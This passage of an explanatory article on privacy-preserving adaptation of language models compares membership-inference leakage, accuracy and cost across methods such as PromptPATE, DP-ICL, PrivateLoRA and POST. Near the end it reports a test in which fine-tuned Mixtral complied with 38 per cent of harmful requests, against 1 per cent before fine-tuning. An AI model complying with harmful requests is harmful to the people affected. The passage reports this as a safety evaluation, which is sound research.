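| Method | Near data, ε = 8 | Far data, ε = 8 | Near data, ε = 0.1 | Far data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| PrivateLoRA | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

At ε = 8, the prefix leaked far more than PrivateLoRA on near data and about the same on far data. Similarity to the pretraining text affected leakage more than overlap with it did. For the prefix, the AUC was 0.90 on books Pythia had seen in pretraining and 0.89 on books held out from the same collection.

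This attack assumes that the attacker has other records from the private dataset. An attacker without them can use the original Pythia 1B, which anyone can download, for comparison. This weaker attack had an average AUC at ε = 8 of 0.55 for the prefix and 0.52 for PrivateLoRA on near data, and about 0.5 for both on far data.

The ranking of methods also changed with the model. On Pythia 1.4B, with near data and ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.68 for the prefix and 0.98 for PrivateLoRA. But the prefix had learned much less, with a loss of 3.54 on held-out books against 3.05 for PrivateLoRA. The comparison on Pythia 1B is fairer because Marek and colleagues matched the losses closely. Similarity had a more consistent effect than the choice of method. Averaged over the four methods at ε = 8, near data leaked more than far data on seven of the nine models, though the difference in AUC was only 0.02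 to 0.10.

Some of the AUCs at ε = 0.1 are above 0.525, the maximum the guarantee allows. Full fine-tuning, for example, reached 0.80 on computer code. Marek and colleagues don't explain this in their account of the setup or the results, but they say the attacker has "an exact understanding of the data split", which may be part of the reason. They joined each dataset into one long text, cut it into pieces of 256 tokens and protected each piece separately. If the target and shadow models were trained on different books, for example, the attack could tell the books apart without detecting any single piece. They also appear to report the best AUC from a range of attack settings, which would raise the scores.

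Some of the training runs may also have been faulty. In a separate test that used no shadow model, Marek and colleagues planted random strings in the near data and measured how well the model remembered them. A model that remembers nothing should score about 1.44. Full fine-tuning scored 1.56 at ε = 8 but 3.74 at ε = 0.1, where memorisation should have been weaker. Until someone explains these results, the AUCs at ε = 8 may also overstate how much individual records leak.

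Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for practical protection, but privacy that strict could remove the benefit of adapting the model. In their tests on Pythia 1B, none of the four methods achieved a lower loss than the unadapted model at ε = 0.1 on any of the six datasets. Even at ε = 8, the loss fell clearly only on the chat dialogues, from 2.75 to about 2.45. There, the prefix had the lowest AUC of the four methods, at 0.62. Other settings might do better, because Marek and colleagues chose theirs to give the methods similar losses. But the high leakage on near data came from cases where private training had barely helped, so an owner would have had little reason to adapt the model.

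### Private text in the pretraining data

These guarantees cover only the data used to adapt the model. If a patient's record was also in the pretraining text, the model may reveal it no matter how much noise the owner adds later. Marek and colleagues raise the concern that pretraining data can be private, citing a 2024 position paper by Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini, and give emails and chatbot conversations as examples. An owner who tells patients that the adapted model is "differentially private" could therefore promise more than the guarantee covers.

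Duan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their methods protect only the prompt data, and left private pretraining to other researchers. Hanke and colleagues deliberately included open models with public pretraining data, which an owner can search for private records. They concede that searching is expensive and may not remove the risk entirely.

Adapting a model privately does little to remove what it has already memorised. Marek and colleagues tested Pythia 1B on 505 passages from the Pile that earlier researchers had found memorised in a larger Pythia model. After most kinds of adaptation, Pythia 1B could still reproduce more than 460 of them word for word. With a prefix trained at ε = 0.1, the number fell to about 430. This drop may reflect damage to the model, because the same prefix raised its loss on held-out books from 3.01 to 3.39.

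## Open and closed models compared for private data

PromptPATE protects private examples from the people who query the finished prompt, but not from the provider that runs the model. To label 500 public texts with 200 teacher prompts, the data owner sends the provider 100,000 requests, each with a private example in plain text. Duan and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the provider could be trusted. For owners who doubt this, they suggested contracts, or encrypted inference, in which the provider runs the model on data it cannot read. In a later blog post, they named protection against malicious providers as future work.

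Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic continued the work on private prompting at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. In 2024, Hanke and five colleagues, all at CISPA and without Papernot, extended both of the original methods to longer text and compared private adaptation of open and closed models. They concluded in their NeurIPS paper, *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations and Outperform their Closed Alternatives*, that an owner of private data should adapt an open model locally. The title of an earlier workshop version lacked the word "Current", which limits the claim to the methods of the time.

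### Three ways for data to leak

Hanke and colleagues checked which of three leaks each method prevents. Private examples can reach the model provider while the data owner builds a prompt. Users' questions reach the provider whenever it runs the model. Private examples can also reach the querying user through the model's answers, and membership attacks exploit this last leak.

| Method | Hides examples from the provider | Hides questions from the provider | Limits what answers reveal | Needs a local open model |
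|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPATE | No | No | Yes | No |
| DP-ICL | No | No | Yes | No |
| DP-FewShotGen, run on a closed model | No | No | Yes | No |
| DP-FewShotGen, run on an open model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DP-OPT | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private training of a local model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wu, Panda and colleagues introduced DP-ICL in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). The method holds a new noisy vote for every user's question, so each answer adds to the privacy loss, and a given ε covers only a limited number of questions. For longer text, the owner collects an answer from each prompt, privately selects words that many of the answers share, and asks the model to write a final answer from those keywords.

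DP-FewShotGen, by Xinyu Tang and colleagues, creates new examples instead of labelling public ones. It starts from a label, such as "fraud", and builds an example one token at a time. At each step, the model predicts the next token from several prompts, each containing different private examples, and the method selects one using a noisy count of the predictions.

In *DP-OPT* (2023), by Junyuan Hong and colleagues, an open model on the data owner's machine writes the whole prompt, including the instruction, using a noisy vote to choose each token. The owner sends only the finished prompt to the closed model, so the privacy guarantee also applies against the provider. Hanke and colleagues consider this partial protection because some of the prompts contained near-copies of phrases from the private data.

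No method for closed models hides the questions from the company running the model. Differential privacy is unsuited to hiding them, because a useful answer has to depend on the question. For the bank, a new complaint may be as sensitive as the old ones in the prompt. If the bank uses a local model, no outside company sees the complaint.

This part of the argument does not depend on any benchmark. It is especially hard to rebut for DP-OPT and the open version of DP-FewShotGen, because an owner who can run an open model to write a prompt could adapt that model instead, without involving the provider.

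### Accuracy on classification

Hanke and colleagues also argue that open models are more accurate and cheaper. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, and the cost of preparing it and answering 10,000 sst2 questions. PromptPATE has a reported ε below 0.3, and the other private methods have an ε of 8.

| Method | Model | sst2 | trec | mpqa | disaster | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
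| PrivateLoRA | Vicuna 7B (open) | 94.8 | 97.3 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 90.3 | $14.58 |
| PrivateLoRA | Llama 3 8B (open) | 96.0 | 96.8 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 90.2 | $28.38 |
| PromptPATE | Claude (closed) | 95.7 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 71.0 | 84.5 | $53.60 |
| DP-OPT | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 92.2 | 68.7 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 81.4 | $8.10 |
| No private data | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 92.4 | 51.8 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 76.3 | $6.00 |
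| PromptPATE | GPT-3 Babbage (closed) | 88.8 | 52.8 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 69.6 | $11.44 |
| DP-ICL | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 95.9 | 16.2 | 90.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 | $138.00 |
| DP-FewShotGen | GPT-3 Babbage (closed) | 72.8 | 51.3 | 73.4 | 59.2 | 64.2 | $1.96 |

DP-OPT's result supports the case for local training. Its prompt, generated with Vicuna 7B, raised GPT-3 Davinci's average score by about five points compared with using no private data. Training Vicuna itself with PrivateLoRA gave an average nine points higher than Davinci's with that prompt, even though Vicuna has about a twenty-fifth as many parameters.

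The 22-point gap between PrivateLoRA on Vicuna and DP-ICL on GPT-4 Turbo is much less informative, because most of it comes from trec. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well on trec as random guessing among the six question types. Hanke and colleagues attribute this to the model's interface, which returned probabilities for only 20 tokens and may have left out the correct label. Without trec, the averages are 88.0 for PrivateLoRA and 85.5 for DP-ICL. On sst2, DP-ICL on GPT-4 Turbo and PrivateLoRA on Llama 3 practically tied.

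Privacy noise does not explain DP-ICL's poor trec results on GPT-3 Babbage either. Hanke and colleagues measured 26.3 per cent accuracy at ε = 8, and Wu and colleagues had got the same figure from a vote without noise. A single unprotected prompt reached 27.0 per cent.

PromptPATE on Claude beat PrivateLoRA on Vicuna on both sentiment tasks, by 0.9 points on sst2 and 4.3 on mpqa, but trailed it by 18 points on trec and 10 on disaster. One likely reason is that a capable model can already recognize a positive review, while the boundaries between question types are partly specific to the dataset. A locally trained model can learn those boundaries from thousands of examples, whereas a student prompt contains only a few.

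The methods also had very different amounts of private data. PrivateLoRA trained on 66,674 examples for sst2 and 5,452 for trec, while PromptPATE on Claude used 800 and 1,600. PrivateLoRA would probably not do as well for an owner with only a few hundred records.

The Claude row also seems to combine results from two versions of the model. Hanke and colleagues label it Claude 2.1, but its sst2 and trec scores are identical to those Duan and colleagues reported for Claude v1 in 2023.

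### The comparison at equal ε

An ε of 8 is a far weaker guarantee than an ε below 0.3, so the comparison in the main table favours PrivateLoRA. Hanke and colleagues published PrivateLoRA's accuracy on Vicuna 7B at several values of ε. The next table shows the averages of those accuracies, with PromptPATE on Claude in the last row.

| Method | ε | sst2 | trec | mpqa | disaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
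| PrivateLoRA | 8 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| PrivateLoRA | 1 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 86.9 |
| PrivateLoRA | 0.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 85.6 |
| PrivateLoRA | 0.3 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 64.4 | 73.6 | 79.4 |
| PromptPATE on Claude | below 0.3 | 95.7 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 71.0 | 84.5 |

At an ε of 0.3, PromptPATE on Claude averages five points higher than PrivateLoRA, with most of that lead coming from mpqa. PrivateLoRA is ahead on trec and disaster even at this ε, and its average overtakes PromptPATE's somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

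Hanke and colleagues compared PrivateLoRA and PromptPATE at equal ε, but they used PromptPATE on GPT-3 Babbage, which is much weaker than Claude. PrivateLoRA led on three of the four tasks even at an ε of 0.1. PromptPATE led only on mpqa, up to an ε of about 0.6. Their claim that open models do better in most privacy regimes therefore holds against Babbage but fails against Claude at the strictest privacy settings.

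This result in PromptPATE's favour depends on its reported ε, which is hard to reconcile with its published noise settings. If the true ε is nearer 1, PrivateLoRA again performs better.

### Summaries and film facts

The gap is wider for dialogue summaries. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on SAMSum at ε = 8, with the cost of preparation and 10,000 summaries.

| Method | Model | ROUGE-L | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
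| DP-ICL | GPT-3 Davinci (closed) | 31.8 | $665.91 |
| DP-ICL | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 33.8 | $449.16 |
| DP-ICL | GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 33.4 | $3,419.42 |
| PromptPATEGen | OpenLLaMA 13B (open) | 34.2 | $19.43 |
| PrivateLoRA | BART-Large (open) | 39.1 | $3.59 |
| PrivateLoRA | Vicuna 7B (open) | 40.2 | $17.47 |
| PrivateLoRA | Mixtral 8x7B (open) | 44.7 | $67.95 |

BART-Large has about 1/500 as many parameters as GPT-3 Davinci, yet it scored seven points higher. Its developers had already fine-tuned it on another summarisation dataset, which gave it an advantage. Privacy noise explains less than half of the gap. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 Davinci four unprotected examples, it scored 34.8, still four points below BART-Large with private training. Most of the difference seems to come from training on thousands of summaries instead of showing the model a few.

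Some of it also comes from ROUGE itself, because the SAMSum reference summaries are short. Hanke and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo's summaries correct but too long. In one chat, a student reports scoring 93 on a French exam and a friend reports 65. The reference summary gives the two marks and adds that the friend passed, while GPT-4 Turbo's summary also includes who congratulated whom. A trained model learns to write short summaries, which raises its score whether or not readers would prefer them.

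For extracting film directors and genres, the only closed-model result is from DP-FewShotGen on GPT-3 Davinci, which scored 80.6 per cent on directors and 64.1 per cent on genres. PrivateLoRA on OpenLLaMA 13B, an open model, scored 94.0 and 76.4 per cent. Hanke and colleagues report the gain on genres as 22.3 points, but the scores in their table differ by 12.3. DP-FewShotGen was cheaper, at $2.78 against $7.25, but PrivateLoRA on the much smaller Pythia 1B beat it on both tasks for $0.39. There is no closed-model result for document question answering because Wu and colleagues ran DP-ICL only on an open model for that task to save money.

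### Who runs the machine

Hanke and colleagues calculated costs using prices from May 2024. For open models, they measured computing time on their own machines and priced it at $0.69 an hour, the rate for renting a suitable graphics processor (GPU) in the cloud. At that rate, the $27.60 cost of training Llama 3 on sst2 corresponds to 40 hours.

The cost estimates are based on rented hardware, but private data stays away from third parties only if the data owner controls the machine. A data owner who rents has to trust the cloud company instead of the model provider. One who wants both privacy and control has to buy and maintain the machine, and the estimates do not include that cost.

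The estimates also include the cost of a GPU only while it is busy. A service that has to answer at any time would keep one running, at about $16.60 a day. A finished PromptPATE prompt on Claude costs $5.36 per 10,000 sst2 questions, so it is cheaper than the constantly running GPU if the service gets fewer than about 31,000 questions a day. DP-ICL on GPT-4 Turbo is cheaper only below about 1,200. The cost of a GPU matters less if a small model is good enough, since RoBERTa Large averaged 89.3 per cent with PrivateLoRA and can run on an ordinary computer.

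Training larger models privately takes expertise as well as hardware. Hanke and colleagues could not train some larger models on their own GPUs, because the software they used for DPSGD did not work properly with a memory-saving number format. They therefore could not use PrivateLoRA on 13-billion-parameter models for the classification tasks.

Anyone who trains an open model also becomes responsible for its behaviour. Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral 8x7B on SAMSum, whose dialogues include some cursing and harassment, and then sent it harmful requests. With a short safety instruction in the prompt, the original model complied with 1 per cent of them. The model complied with 38 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 9 per cent after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. The researchers suggest that private fine-tuning limits the damage from unsafe examples because it limits the influence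 of every example.

### The case for closed models

Hanke and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that closed models were still better at many tasks. Neptune's *Open LLMs are Necessary For Current Private Adaptations* (2025), a commentary on their paper, describes the gap as narrowing, but the strongest models are still closed. Short classification tasks and ROUGE scores reveal little of their extra ability, which could matter far more to a hospital that wants a model to reason through a long patient history than to a bank that wants one to sort complaints.

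A closed model is also more dependable in that the provider keeps it running, but the provider controls the interface that private methods rely on. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 Babbage and Davinci in early 2024. DP-FewShotGen needs to read and adjust token probabilities in the same request, and Hanke and colleagues could not get usable output when they tried this on newer GPT models. They suspected the cause was a defence against attempts to steal parts of a model through its interface.

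The data owner must still trust a closed model's provider. A contract can forbid the provider to keep or reuse the data, but the provider still receives it, and a breach could expose it. Encrypted inference would remove that exposure, but in 2024 Hanke and colleagues considered it still in its infancy for models as large as the closed ones. Another approach uses hardware that shields a computation from the machine's operator, so the owner trusts the chip's design instead. Either approach would hide both the examples and the questions from the provider. The answers could still reveal the examples to users, so the owner would also need differential privacy.

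### Tuning on a small copy

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, propose a compromise called POST. Boenisch and Dziedzic were again among the researchers. The data owner trains a soft prompt on a small copy of the provider's model, and the provider converts it for the full model. This takes three steps:

1. The provider makes the small copy by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Wang and colleagues cut Llama 2 7B from 32 layers to two. One copy serves all customers, and it is deliberately too weak to replace the paid model.
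2. The owner trains a soft prompt on the copy with PromptDPSGD, on local hardware, and sends the provider only the prompt.
3. The provider trains a new prompt for the large model, using public text and the owner's prompt as a guide.

The third step is necessary because a soft prompt fits the model it was trained on. Let S be the small model with the owner's prompt p, and L the large model with the new prompt r. For each public text x, the provider minimises

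(1 − α) · D(L(r, x), S(p, x)) + α · D(L(r, x) − L(x), S(p, x) − S(x)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one output is from another. The first term makes the large model copy the small model's answers. On its own, this would also copy the small model's mistakes. The second term copies only the change that the prompt makes to the answers, and a larger α gives it more weight. Wang and colleagues recommend this when the small model is weak or the large one already does well without a prompt. The transfer uses no private data, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss.

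The table gives accuracy on Llama 2 7B at ε = 8. Wang and colleagues tried two public datasets for each task, and the POST columns show the better and worse results.

| Private data | Large model, no prompt | Small model, private prompt | POST, better public data | POST, worse public data | Private prompt trained on the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sst2 (film reviews) | 78.7 | 71.0 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
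| tweet (sentiment) | 44.5 | 48.2 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 62.4 |
| arisetv (news topics) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 83.7 |
| mpqa (sentiment) | 53.1 | 68.9 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 86.0 |

With the better public data, POST came within six points of training directly on the large model, and within about one point on sst2 and arisetv. With the worse data, it did slightly worse on arisetv than the large model with no prompt, and on mpqa it did no better than the small model. It is not always obvious which public data will work better. On mpqa, a sentiment task, a set of yes-or-no questions worked better than film reviews at ε = 8, but film reviews worked better without privacy noise. The provider cannot test the options on the private data, so an owner may get a result closer to the one from the worse data.

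POST also saves computing time. On GPT2-XL, training and transferring a prompt for sst2 took 409 minutes on one GPU, compared with 2,660 minutes for training one on the full model. The provider has to distill the model once, which takes another 1,203 minutes.

Wang and colleagues found that POST did much better than DP-OPT when the owner could run only a small model. With GPT-2 as the local model, POST reached 89.9 per cent on sst2 and DP-OPT reached 72.6. The comparison favours POST because DP-OPT needs a capable local model to write its prompt, but it is a fair test for an owner with little hardware. Local training is still the better option for an owner with enough hardware. POST scored 37.8 per cent on trec and 58.6 on disaster, while at the same ε PrivateLoRA had reached 97.3 and 81.3 on Vicuna, a model of the same size.

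So far, POST has been tested only on open models, without their makers' involvement: RoBERTa-base, GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B. To use it on a closed model, a data owner would need the provider to distil the model, hand over the distilled copy and accept soft prompts. Even then, the provider would see every question that users send, a problem Wang and colleagues leave to research on private inference.
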